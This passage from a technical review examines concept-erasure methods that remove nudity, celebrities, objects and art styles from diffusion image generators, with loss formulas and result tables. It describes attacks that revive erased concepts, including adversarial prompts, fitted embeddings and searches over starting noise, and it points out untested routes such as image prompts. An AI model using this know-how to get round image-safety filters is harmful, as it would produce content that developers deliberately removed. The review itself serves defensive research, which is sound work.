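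They give two reasons for the mismatch. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the clean estimate $\hat z$ is the error in the noise prediction multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, so training on one also trains the other. Some few-step models output a blend instead:

$$f_\theta(z_t,t,c) = a_t z_t + b_t \hat z$$

The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ vary with the timestep. Unless $a_t=0$ and $b_t=1$, the noise error is not a reliable measure of the output error. Patel and colleagues don't give the coefficients for the models they tested, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

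The other reason is that few-step sampling depends on consistency: estimates of the finished image from neighbouring noise levels should agree. Neither the noise error nor the image error measures that agreement. CePU measures it directly, by adding the same noise to the same picture at two levels and comparing the outputs:

$$q_\theta(z) = \|f_\theta(z_t,t,c) - f_\theta(z_{t-k},t-k,c)\|^2$$

The gap $k$ is 20 of the 1,000 timesteps. CePU replaces $d(z)$ in the preference loss with $q_\theta(z) - q_{\theta^*}(z)$. Training makes the estimates agree more for the safe picture and less for the unsafe one, treating the estimate at the lower noise level as fixed. A retention loss keeps the edited model's estimates for safe pictures with safe prompts close to the original model's.

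The mathematical case for this replacement is incomplete, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. The error in the final estimate is the sum of the differences between neighbouring estimates, and squaring that sum produces cross terms that CePU leaves out. Patel and colleagues give a two-step example in which this omission reverses the sign of the reward. The exact reward is $+\tfrac12$, but CePU's is $-\tfrac12$.

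Patel and colleagues erased Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt from two distilled versions of DreamShaper, a model based on Stable Diffusion. They used SDEdit to make image pairs from 64 prompts per person, replacing the name with "a woman" or "a man". The table shows how often a detector recognised Jolie and the average rate for four other celebrities. SafetyDPO is another preference method.

| Method | Jolie, version 8 | Others, version 8 | Jolie, version 7 | Others, version 7 |
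|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 60.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 69.1 |
| DUO | 0.0 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| SafetyDPO | 0.0 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 54.3 |
| CePU | 0.0 | 55.1 | 18.8 | 49.6 |

CePU removes Jolie from version 8 with much less damage to the other celebrities, but on version 7 it still leaves her recognisable in almost a fifth of images. The results for Pitt are better, at 0 and 7.8 percent. The table uses $\beta=1{,}000$ for CePU and 250 for the other two methods. The losses measure different errors, so equal values of $\beta$ would not mean equal strength, but the choice of $\beta$ does affect the results. At $\beta=500$ on version 8, DUO preserves the other celebrities at 59.8 percent and leaves Jolie recognisable in 29.7 percent of images.

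**Nudity.** The pairs came from 800 prompts. The next table gives the percentage reduction in NudeNet detections across six sets of prompts and the LPIPS change in images from 1,000 harmless prompts. SD-Turbo is a few-step model distilled by a different technique.

| Method and $\beta$ | DreamShaper 8, reduction | LPIPS | SD-Turbo, reduction | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, 100 | 90.4 | 0.054 | 88.8 | 0.084 |
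| DUO, 250 | 27.2 | 0.016 | 39.5 | 0.024 |
| CePU, 100 | 98.0 | 0.135 | 98.1 | 0.198 |
| CePU, 500 | 95.8 | 0.083 | 99.3 | 0.079 |
| CePU, 1,000 | 92.8 | 0.035 | 92.5 | 0.040 |

On few-step models, DUO at $\beta=100$ removes about 90 percent of detections, but CePU at $\beta=1{,}000$ removes slightly more and changes harmless images less. CePU's success on SD-Turbo is harder to explain, because that model's training doesn't enforce the consistency that the derivation relies on.

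Developers could instead erase the concept before distilling the model. Patel and colleagues tried this with DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and detections on I2P fell from 291 to 21, and were at 20 after distillation. Applying CePU to an already distilled model left 19 detections and took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while distillation took about 24 hours on four.

**Objects.** A picture of a chainsaw has no obvious safe counterpart, because many things could replace the chainsaw. Patel and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred picture from the loss and kept only the term for the unwanted object:

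$$L_{\text{object}} = -\log S\big(\beta\,[q_\theta(z^-) - q_{\theta^*}(z^-)]\big)$$

When each of ten object classes was erased in turn from DreamShaper 8, average recognition of the erased class fell from 64.1 percent to zero, while recognition of the other nine fell only from 62.2 to 60.9 percent. DUO, with its preferred picture also removed, left the erased class at 14.5 percent and the others at 61.7 percent.

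This version reintroduces the ambiguity that pairs were meant to resolve, so the retention loss has to protect everything the object shares with other images. The retention loss is trained on the same nine classes that the test uses to measure side effects, so the small drop in recognition is only weak evidence about the effect on other objects.

### What the tests leave open

All of CePU's robustness tests use text prompts, and its training conditions both images in each pair on the prompt for the unwanted image. The sampler ran without guidance, so each generated image depended only on the conditional prediction. The results therefore don't show what happens with an empty prompt, which the preference loss never uses.

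Inversion would need some adaptation here because the four-step sampler adds fresh random noise between steps, so the starting latent does not determine the image as it does with DDIM. A one-step model adds no later noise, which makes a search over starting noise practical. An easier test would be to have the erased model denoise a partly noised picture of Jolie with an empty prompt. A detector could then check whether she returns more often than in the same test on a model that never learned her face.

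## Adding reference images to prompt-based erasure

DUO and CePU replace ESD's loss with one based on a preference between two pictures. Co-Erasing and TICoE keep ESD's negatively guided target and add pictures of the concept to the training inputs. Co-Erasing encodes each picture as a condition alongside the prompt, while TICoE uses a noised version of the picture as the latent.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced Co-Erasing in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, arguing that words describe a visual concept too loosely to erase it. They found that words with no obvious link to nudity, such as "rhodesian" and "birth", could still lead to nude images. Using CLIP, they also found that the nude images erased models still produced were closer to the original model's nude images than to the word "nudity". This is weak evidence, because CLIP scores tend to be higher between two images than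 between an image and a text.

Li, Xu and colleagues' test of longer word lists somewhat weakens the case for reference images. When ESD erased nudity using one word, UnlearnDiffAtk (a prompt search that some papers call UDA) succeeded 76 percent of the time. The rate fell to 38 percent with seven words and 30 percent with ten, while FID rose only from 17.3 to 17.8. They describe this as a plateau, but the last three words still lowered the success rate by eight percentage points.

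### Co-Erasing: a picture as a second condition

Before training, the original model generates pictures of the concept from a prompt such as "a photo of church". Li, Xu and colleagues used 200 pictures for nudity, 200 for each object and 50 for each painting style. A classifier removes the poor ones, and each training step uses one of the remaining pictures, chosen at random.

The image branch is IP-Adapter, which adds its own attention output to that of each text layer. The loss is ESD's, with both conditions present:

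$$L = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{text}},c_{\text{img}}) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_{\text{text}},c_{\text{img}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

After training, the image branch is no longer needed, and the edited model takes text prompts as before.

A picture of a church may also contain trees, which the erasure should spare. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore use the concept's name to filter the picture's features. Let $X$ be the picture and $Y$ the name:

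$$c_{\text{img}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = E_{\text{image}}(X),\quad K = V = E_{\text{text}}(Y)$$

The filter compares each image vector with the text vectors and replaces it with a weighted average of those it matches best. In the paper's example, the filter picks out the cross and Gothic windows of a church but not the trees.

Taken literally, the formula takes all its values from the text encoder, so the picture affects only the proportions in which the text vectors mix. Because softmax weights always add up to 1, a vector for a tree does not disappear but also becomes a mixture of vectors for "church". This keeps trees out of the condition, but it also discards most of the visual detail the pictures were meant to supply. The code may work differently, since the paper shows maps of the selected image regions and the published training command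 includes a blur setting that the formula lacks.

The code that Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) released as *Co-Erasing* also splits training into two stages. It starts from a model already edited with ESD, then trains all the weights on the images for 1,500 steps. An option named "text_uncond" in the image stage suggests that the text prompt is empty there. If so, the code applies the text and image conditions one after the other, not together as in the formula.

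### What the pictures add

The table shows the effect of adding reference images and then the filter. Attack success is the percentage of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks that succeed, and FID is measured on everyday captions.

| Concept | Attack: text only | With pictures | With filter | FID: text only | With pictures | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76.1 | 32.6 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 18.8 |
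| Van Gogh | 32.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.7 | 27.2 | 17.4 |
| Parachute | 54.0 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 17.0 |
| Church | 60.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Tench | 36.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 18.3 |

Adding reference images makes the erasure much harder to undo through text, but without the filter it also damages other images the model generates. The filter repairs most of that damage. Small differences in FID mean little here because the paper reports values about two points apart for the same method and concept in different tables.

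For nudity, full Co-Erasing also compares well with AdvUnlearn, which had an attack success rate of 21.1 percent, an FID of 20.2 and a CLIP score of 0.273. Co-Erasing's CLIP score was 0.302. Pictures from the original model worked better than real ones, which gave an attack success rate of 33.9 percent and an FID of 23.9. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that generated pictures better represent what the model has learned.

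Other groups got weaker results. Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, report that the attack for nudity succeeded 70.7 percent of the time against Co-Erasing, only slightly less than the 76.1 percent they list for ESD. They used a lower detection threshold than Li, Xu and colleagues (0.5 instead of 0.75), which flags more images, and they were testing a competitor to their own method. Still, the gap between 17.0 and 70.7 percent is too large to ignore.

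Bi-Erasing trains the model away from pictures of the concept and towards pictures of a safe alternative. Its ablation measured how often nudity appeared in 500 images from five plain prompts. The rate was 91 percent for the unedited model, 48 percent after training with text alone, and 32 percent after training with text and both kinds of picture. Training with the pictures and no text left the rate at 90 percent.

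Training a model's response to pictures may barely change its response to words. The edited model receives only words when it generates, so training on pictures can help only through shared weights. Co-Erasing without text did much better, with nudity in 5.1 percent of images before any attack. Its code trains in two stages, which may explain the difference, because the image training starts from a model that already resists prompts that name the concept.

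### TICoE: mixing prompts

Text-image collaborative erasing (TICoE) also begins with 200 pictures from the original model. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presented it as a way to block more wordings of a concept while sparing things that merely look like it.

To cover more wordings, a language model writes many short descriptions of the concept. The text encoder turns each into an embedding $e_i$, and every training step draws a random mixture:

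$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Suppose the descriptions are "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower", with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but take just two for each, say (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4). The mixture is then

$$0.5\,(1.0,\,0.2) + 0.3\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 0.2\,(0.2,\,0.4) = (0.72,\,0.42)$$

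This point lies inside the triangle formed by the three embeddings. The next step might draw weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and train on a point nearer to "church tower".

Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that such a mixture is always a valid blend of the descriptions' meanings, but the arithmetic guarantees only that it lies between their embeddings. TICoE mixes the embeddings position by position, so the first word's position blends "gothic" with "ancient" and "church". It can then add random noise, and it normalises the result. Either step can move the mixture outside the triangle formed by the embeddings.

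The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. All its parameters equal $1/\tau$, with $\tau = 0.7$ by default, so a larger $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer prompts. The supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* explains this correctly, but the main text states the opposite.

The number of prompts also affects the mixtures. With three prompts at the default $\tau$, each weight averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 50 prompts, each averages 0.02 and almost never exceeds 0.2, so the mixtures cluster around the average embedding and rarely come close to any one description. This may be why adding more prompts didn't keep improving the erasure of guns. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 12 percent of the time with 20 prompts and 22 percent with 50.

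### TICoE: fusing the picture into the latent

TICoE encodes a reference picture as a latent and adds noise at a random timestep, which gives the usual $z_t$. It then makes copies of $z_t$ at full size, three-quarter size and half size, and treats each position in each copy as a token. For a latent of 64 by 64 positions, that makes 4,096 + 2,304 + 1,024 = 7,424 tokens. A small transformer lets all of them exchange information, so that fine detail can draw on the wider scene. TICoE keeps the output for the full-size tokens, reshapes it into a latent $F(z_t)$ and adds it to the original:

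$$z_{\text{fused}} = z_t + \lambda F(z_t)$$

The default $\lambda$ is 0.5. Both the edited and the frozen model then receive the fused latent, and the loss again follows ESD:

$$L = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{fused}},t,e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}},t,\varnothing) + \gamma\, g\big\|^2$$

$$g = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}},t,e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_{\text{fused}},t,\varnothing)$$

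Here $\gamma$, set to 1, plays the part of ESD's $\eta$. Training adjusts the U-Net and the small transformer together.

TICoE's latents come from fixed pictures, so the concept stays present throughout training, which may not be true of ESD's self-generated latents. But a sampler does not normally give the U-Net latents like TICoE's fused ones.

The U-Net's timestep input indicates how much noise and signal the latent should contain, and the added term changes that balance. In the single-number example from VisualErase, $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$, the clean latent is 1.0 and the noise is 0.5, so $z_t = 1.1$. If $F(z_t)$ is 0.4, the fused latent is 1.3. A denoiser that still predicted the noise correctly would then estimate the clean latent as $(1.3 - 0.3)/0.8 = 1.25$ instead of 1.0. At high noise, where $\alpha_t = 0.1$, the same shift of 0.2 would move the estimate by 2.0.

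Li, Xiong and colleagues do not say whether the transformer stays in place after training. If they remove it, the U-Net receives ordinary latents, and the loss never measured its error on those. If they keep it, it has to run at every sampling step, and users can leave it out, as they can with IRECE.

Joint training may also create a shortcut that lowers the loss without erasing anything from the U-Net. At the start, the edited and frozen models are identical, so the loss equals $(1+\gamma)^2\|g\|^2$. Training can lower this by making the U-Net unlearn the concept, but it can also do so by making the transformer produce latents on which the prompt has little effect.

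The method still works on text prompts despite these problems. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered guns 2 percent of the time with full TICoE and 16 percent without the picture component. Without the prompt mixtures, the rate was 38 percent, so the text component seems to contribute more. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 test prompts. The picture component would then account for roughly seven images.

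### Robustness and cost

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested five concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate in percent and the FID on 10,000 everyday captions.

| Concept | Attack: ESD | Co-Erasing | TICoE | FID: ESD | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 20 | 10 | 2 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 30.9 |
| Nudity | 71 | 56 | 42 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 32.8 |
| Van Gogh | 16 | 20 | 2 | 30.4 | 34.3 | 31.7 |
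| Church | 76 | 12 | 5 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Tench | 64 | 18 | 14 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 31.6 |

TICoE has the lowest attack success for every concept, and its FID is close to ESD's. The FID values are much higher than in the Co-Erasing paper, and the comparison includes no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much each method reduces image quality. Training took 52 minutes for TICoE, 44 for ESD and 121 for Co-Erasing.

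The nudity rates are hard to interpret because the detector's list of exposed parts includes feet, armpits and bellies, so a clothed person with bare feet could count as a successful attack. This may partly explain why Co-Erasing did worse here than in its own paper, but it can't explain the Van Gogh result, where Co-Erasing's rate was 20 percent here and 2 percent in the original tests.

### Cameras mistaken for guns

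FID on everyday captions would hardly change if erasing guns from a model also erased cameras. Li, Xiong and colleagues devised Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP) to measure this kind of loss. They choose concepts that share a shape or a setting with the erased one and generate images of them with the edited model. They give no formula, but the scores appear to be the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognises the related concept, so higher is better.

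| Model | Phone (gun erased) | Camera (gun erased) | Umbrella (gun erased) | Dolphin (tench erased) | Whale (tench erased) | Goldfish (tench erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| ESD | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 93.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 75.6 | 59.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 87.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| TICoE | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |

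Co-Erasing does badly, particularly on cameras and goldfish. Li, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to its reference images, from which the model may learn to suppress a shape or pose along with the object. TICoE stays close to the original model throughout.

In a further comparison for "gun", every method used TICoE's bank of prompts. Co-Erasing scored 30.16 percent, ESD 60.32 percent and TICoE 92.06 percent. These figures probably cover only cameras, because TICoE's score matches its camera score in the main comparison. All three are multiples of 1/63, which suggests that Co-Erasing preserved the camera in 19 of 63 images and TICoE in 58.

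The shared prompts, meant to make the comparison fairer, hurt methods that were not designed for them. UCE scored 87.3 percent with its own prompts but 39.7 percent with the shared ones. TICoE also benefited from tuning. Its default settings score best on MCP in every reported sweep, and using 100 reference pictures instead of 200 lowered its score from 92.1 to 74.6 percent. That is still above ESD and Co-Erasing, but below UCE with its own prompts.

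The test prompts need checking too. One published prompt for "camera" describes a half-length portrait of a woman in designer clothes and doesn't mention a camera, so a model that drew it correctly would probably lose a point.

It is also unclear whether TICoE's pictures protect cameras, because the ablation that removes them has no MCP score. MCP was 71.4 percent at $\lambda = 0.25$, 92.1 at 0.5 and 79.4 at 1.0, so the fused latent seems to affect related content, though a larger contribution from it is not always better. Other measures of over-erasure would be a useful check, because TICoE's own authors designed MCP and tuned the method for it.

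### Trained with images, tested with text

Co-Erasing and TICoE both learn from images, but neither paper tests whether an image can recover the erased concept. Li, Xu and colleagues tested ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. They also tested CCE, which supplies a fitted embedding as text input. CCE recovered nudity 19.3 percent of the time against Co-Erasing and 74.6 percent against ESD. Li, Xiong and colleagues used ordinary prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, while Chen and colleagues used ordinary prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk. None of the three groups tried an image prompt, a partly noised image or an inverted latent.

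Good results against text attacks do not predict how well a method does on those tests. When Xiang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with Van Gogh's style erased, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, but the text-free probe TINA+ succeeded 68 percent of the time. They did not test Co-Erasing or TICoE. Both methods use the empty-prompt prediction only to build the target, and neither published loss trains the edited model's own prediction when text and image conditions are both absent. VisualErase's ablation suggests this is a serious gap.

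Co-Erasing might do better against image-prompt adapters. Its image branch uses IP-Adapter's own weights, so a user who reattached the adapter and supplied a picture of the concept would give the model something close to its training input, though the adapter would pass on the picture's features without the text filter. The corresponding test for TICoE is to add noise to a photograph of a gun and have the edited U-Net denoise it, once with the prompt "gun" and once with an empty prompt. Repeating both runs without the small transformer would also test whether the erasure depends on the fused latent.

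## Training against starting noise and embeddings that revive the concept

Co-Erasing and TICoE gather their pictures before training starts, so the pictures stay the same while the model changes. Adversarial training instead searches for an input on which the current model still produces the concept, updates the model on that input, and repeats. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers train a classifier on pictures altered to fool it.

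Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as one problem nested inside another. In their method, AdvUnlearn, the two problems are

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The inner problem is to find, with the weights fixed, a prompt $c'$ close to the concept's name $c$ that makes the edited model respond as the original model responded to $c$. The outer problem is to adjust the weights using ESD's loss on that prompt, which is now held fixed. AdvUnlearn approximates both by taking 30 small steps on the prompt and one on the weights, and repeating this 1,000 times.

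The search for inputs that revive the erased concept could just as well vary the starting noise. But training protects mainly against the kinds of input searched, and the first methods searched only text inputs.

### Searching among prompts and embeddings

Adversarial training made ESD harder to attack but made its images worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a retention loss on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. They also tried training the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The table shows UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate in percent after they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with FID on everyday captions.

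| Method | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn on the U-Net | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn on the text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Retention restored the quality of the U-Net's images but removed most of the gain in robustness. The text encoder did better on both image quality and robustness, and it also works in related models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the attack's success rate from 95.7 to 16.2 percent, but in DreamShaper only from 90.1 to 61.3 percent.

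AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so a user who holds the weights can easily put the original back. It leaves the U-Net unchanged, and with an empty prompt the encoder gives the U-Net the same vectors for every picture. That would explain why AdvUnlearn stops most prompt attacks on Van Gogh's style but not TINA+, a probe that uses no text.

The inner search makes training slow. Each iteration takes 79 seconds, so the full 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours on one graphics card. Using a single attack step cuts this to about 3.4 hours, but attack success rises to 28.9 percent.

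Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, reduced the computation by searching for the perturbation at a single timestep, which they had found was enough to bring nudity back in an ESD model. RACE adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the encoded prompt $c$ and adjusts it to revive the concept, keeping every entry of $\delta$ within a small limit. It then trains the edited model on ESD's loss with $c+\delta$ in place of $c$, while the target still uses the unperturbed name.

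However, searches that use less compute find weaker inputs. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches on partly erased models, using CLIP to score how closely the resulting images matched the concept. A search with 100 samples of noise and timestep scored 26.2 on average, compared with 25.0 for ten samples, as in AdvUnlearn's procedure, and 23.8 for one sample, as in RACE's.

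S-GRACE uses one sample and adds a term that keeps the embedding's meaning close to the concept's name. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity 12.7 percent of the time with this term and 73.9 percent without it. Removing either of the two terms that limit changes to the text encoder reduced attack success to zero but raised FID to around 90. Training takes four minutes.

Embeddings fitted to pictures, as in the CCE attack, are harder to defend against than prompts, because they can take values that no word has. Against AdvUnlearn, CCE recovered nudity 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk, and Van Gogh's style 28 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is vulnerable to CCE too.

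STEREO (2025) uses embeddings learned from images in its training. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO resists CCE, unlike AdvUnlearn and RACE, but lowers image quality. These embeddings still enter the model as text, and in Xiang and colleagues' tests, TINA+ recovered the concept from STEREO models 46 to 94 percent of the time.

### A different target: AEGIS

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that adversarial training also needs a better target. After using ESD to erase "nudity", they found that the model's predictions had changed considerably for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic". AEGIS therefore replaces the name in ESD's target with a second optimised embedding, $c'$:

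$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

At each training step, AEGIS adjusts $c'$ to reduce the sum of two squared distances: from the original model's prediction for $c'$ to its prediction for the concept's name, and from that same prediction for $c'$ to the edited model's prediction for the name. The sum is smallest when the prediction for $c'$ is halfway between the two predictions for the name, so $c'$ moves as the erasure changes the edited model. Li and colleagues describe $c'$ as approaching the semantic centre of the concept, but this is an interpretation, because the formula contains no synonyms.

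AEGIS needs no retention prompts. It compares the gradient of the erasure loss, $g_e$, with the change in the weights so far, $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$. If the next step would carry the weights further in the direction they have already moved, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

$$g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

When $\omega = 1$, the new step is perpendicular to the earlier change, so the weights drift from their original values more slowly. Training starts with $\omega$ at zero and raises it gradually so that the early steps can erase the concept with little constraint.

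UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity 8.5 percent of the time against AEGIS and 52.1 percent when $c'$ was left out. FID was about the same, at 17.4 and 17.5. Li and colleagues' comparison with AdvUnlearn is flawed because it combines results from two versions of that method. The 64.8 percent attack success rate they list comes from the U-Net version, while the FID of 19.3 comes from the text-encoder version, whose attack success rate is 21.1 percent.

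Scores for STEREO also vary between papers. Li and colleagues report scores against UnlearnDiffAtk of 30 percent for Van Gogh and 14.1 percent for nudity, while Yin and colleagues report 0 and 31.0 percent. Small differences between papers are therefore weak evidence of which defence is stronger. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS with three prompt attacks, none of which supplies an image or a chosen latent.

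### Adaptive Noise Sampling

The starting noise can bring an erased concept back without any attack. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues tested this in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026) on models with nudity erased. They generated one image for each of 200 prompts with a fixed random seed, then 20 more per prompt with other seeds. Among prompts whose first image showed no nudity, changing only the noise brought nudity back in up to 55 percent of generations.

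The 55 percent comes from Forget-Me-Not, which is designed to weaken the cross-attention to a concept. It barely worked here, and a detector still found nudity in 81 percent of all its images, compared with 4 to 25 percent for the four methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues later improved.

One seed per prompt gave a fair estimate of the average failure rate. ESD failed on 14.0 percent of images with the fixed seed and 12.8 percent with 20 seeds. But passing with a single seed doesn't show that a particular prompt is safe. The published counts imply that ESD prompts that passed the first time failed in 7 percent of later generations, while those that failed the first time failed again in about half.

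As erasure takes hold, fewer starting latents lead to the concept, so an ordinary training step is increasingly likely to use one that doesn't. Adaptive Noise Sampling concentrates training on those that still do. It works with many existing erasure losses, and each step runs as follows:

1. The current model generates complete images of the concept from 20 random starting latents.
2. A classifier gives each image a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept.
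3. Dividing each score by the batch average $\bar a$, plus a small constant $\gamma = 0.0001$, gives a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar a + \gamma}$$

4. The method keeps the four images with the largest weights, adds noise to their latents at random timesteps, and multiplies each one's erasure loss by its weight before updating the model.

Take a batch of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 (ignoring $\gamma$). If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on the first two images, the batch loss is

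$$\tfrac14(3.6\,L_1 + 0.4\,L_2) = 0.9\,L_1 + 0.1\,L_2$$

An ordinary average would give each of the four losses a weight of 0.25. Weighting the losses by score instead has the same long-run effect as drawing each starting latent with probability proportional to its normal probability times its score.

The weights depend on the scores relative to one another, so they barely change if every score falls tenfold. Training therefore keeps suppressing the concept when it is nearly gone. But an image scoring 0.09 late in training can get the same weight as one scoring 0.9 did at the start, even if the low score is a false alarm. However, the method tolerates a poor classifier. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added heavy noise to the images before scoring them, failures of ESD with this weighting rose from 201 to 308 out of 4,000, still well below the 510 for ordinary ESD.

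Training used one nudity detector and testing used another, and five people also judged a smaller set of images. The table gives percentages before and after adding Adaptive Noise Sampling. EAP is a method that searches for the content that most needs protection. "Returns" is the rate among prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

| Method | Returns | Detector, all images | Human judges | UnlearnDiffAtk |
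|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7 → 2 | 12.8 → 5.0 | 24.0 → 2.8 | 76.4 → 23.3 |
| ACE | 4 → 0.5 | 12.3 → 1.5 | 24.6 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| EAP | 25 → 10 | 28.6 → 16.0 | 37.0 → 18.6 | 21.7 → 15.6 |
| Receler | 12 → 6 | 17.3 → 8.2 | 33.0 → 21.8 | 19.1 → 11.9 |

The relative reductions in the "Returns" column average 67.2 percent. The human judgments support the direction of the results, but in most cases people saw more nudity than the detector did. With Receler, people still found nudity in more than a fifth of images after the change.

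Training on difficult noise also helped against prompt attacks, most of all for ESD. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 45.7 to 35.6 percent against ESD and from 53.1 to 32.4 percent against EAP. Image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly for ESD and by more for Receler, but worsened from 18.5 to 19.0 for ACE and from 16.7 to 17.8 for EAP.

The method also reduced failures on newer generators, though by less. Combining it with DUO on Stable Diffusion 3 lowered failures from 31.1 to 23.5 percent of images, and combining it with another eraser on FLUX.1-dev lowered them from 25.1 to 17.6 percent.

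In the artistic-style experiments, accuracy on other styles rose by exactly 2.12 percentage points in nine of ten separate erasures for EAP, and by exactly 2.51 points in nine of ten for ESD. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so these results deserve little weight until another group repeats the experiment.

**Training time.** Generating and scoring 20 images takes 44 seconds per training step. Although the method needs fewer steps (500 instead of 2,000 for ACE), total training time on one Nvidia A100 processor rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes for ACE, and from 4 hours 28 minutes to 7 hours 32 minutes for ESD.

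A smaller search gives much of the benefit. With four candidates and one update image, the scan takes 9 seconds and ACE's failures fall from 491 to 119. At the full setting, they fall to 60.

Finding the rare starting latents that still lead to the concept requires a search, because random sampling usually misses them. If 5 percent of starting latents lead to the concept, a batch of 20 has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is 0.2 percent, and a run of 500 steps would include about one such latent in total.

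### Searching for noise in one-step models

Two months later, the same group added such a search to erasure training. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, call the method Adversarial Noise Unlearning. It keeps the concept's prompt fixed and treats the starting latent as the quantity to optimise. If $G_\theta(z_T,c)$ is the image that the current model generates, the search tries to increase

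$$J(z_T) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j\big(G_\theta(z_T,c),\,c\big) + K(z_T)$$

Each $r_j$ is a reward model, a network that scores how well an image matches its prompt or how much people would like it, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. The term $K$ keeps the latent's length close to that of ordinary noise. The search starts from a random draw, follows the gradient of $J$, and keeps the latent with the best score. The outer step then applies an existing erasure loss with that latent, and the next search uses the updated model and starts from a new draw.

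Such a search uses a gradient, which measures how a small change in the starting latent would alter the finished image. In a 50-step sampler, the gradient must pass back through 50 U-Net evaluations, or 100 with guidance. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, the models used here, can generate an image in a single step, so the gradient passes through the U-Net once. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that the optimisation takes an average of 0.55 seconds and uses about 20 gigabytes of memory on an A100, but they don't say whether the time covers one update or the whole search.

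They compared five erasure methods on SD-Turbo, again with 200 nudity prompts and 20 seeds each. The table gives the number of failures out of 4,000 images. "Short training" uses the ordinary method with as few updates as the adversarial version. AGE searches for a suitable concept to replace the erased one.

| Method | Ordinary training | Short training | Adaptive Noise Sampling | Adversarial noise |
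|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 374 | 1,386 | 671 | 308 |
| EAP | 297 | 672 | 478 | 168 |
| Receler | 675 | 526 | 516 | 65 |
| ESD | 800 | 812 | 412 | 343 |
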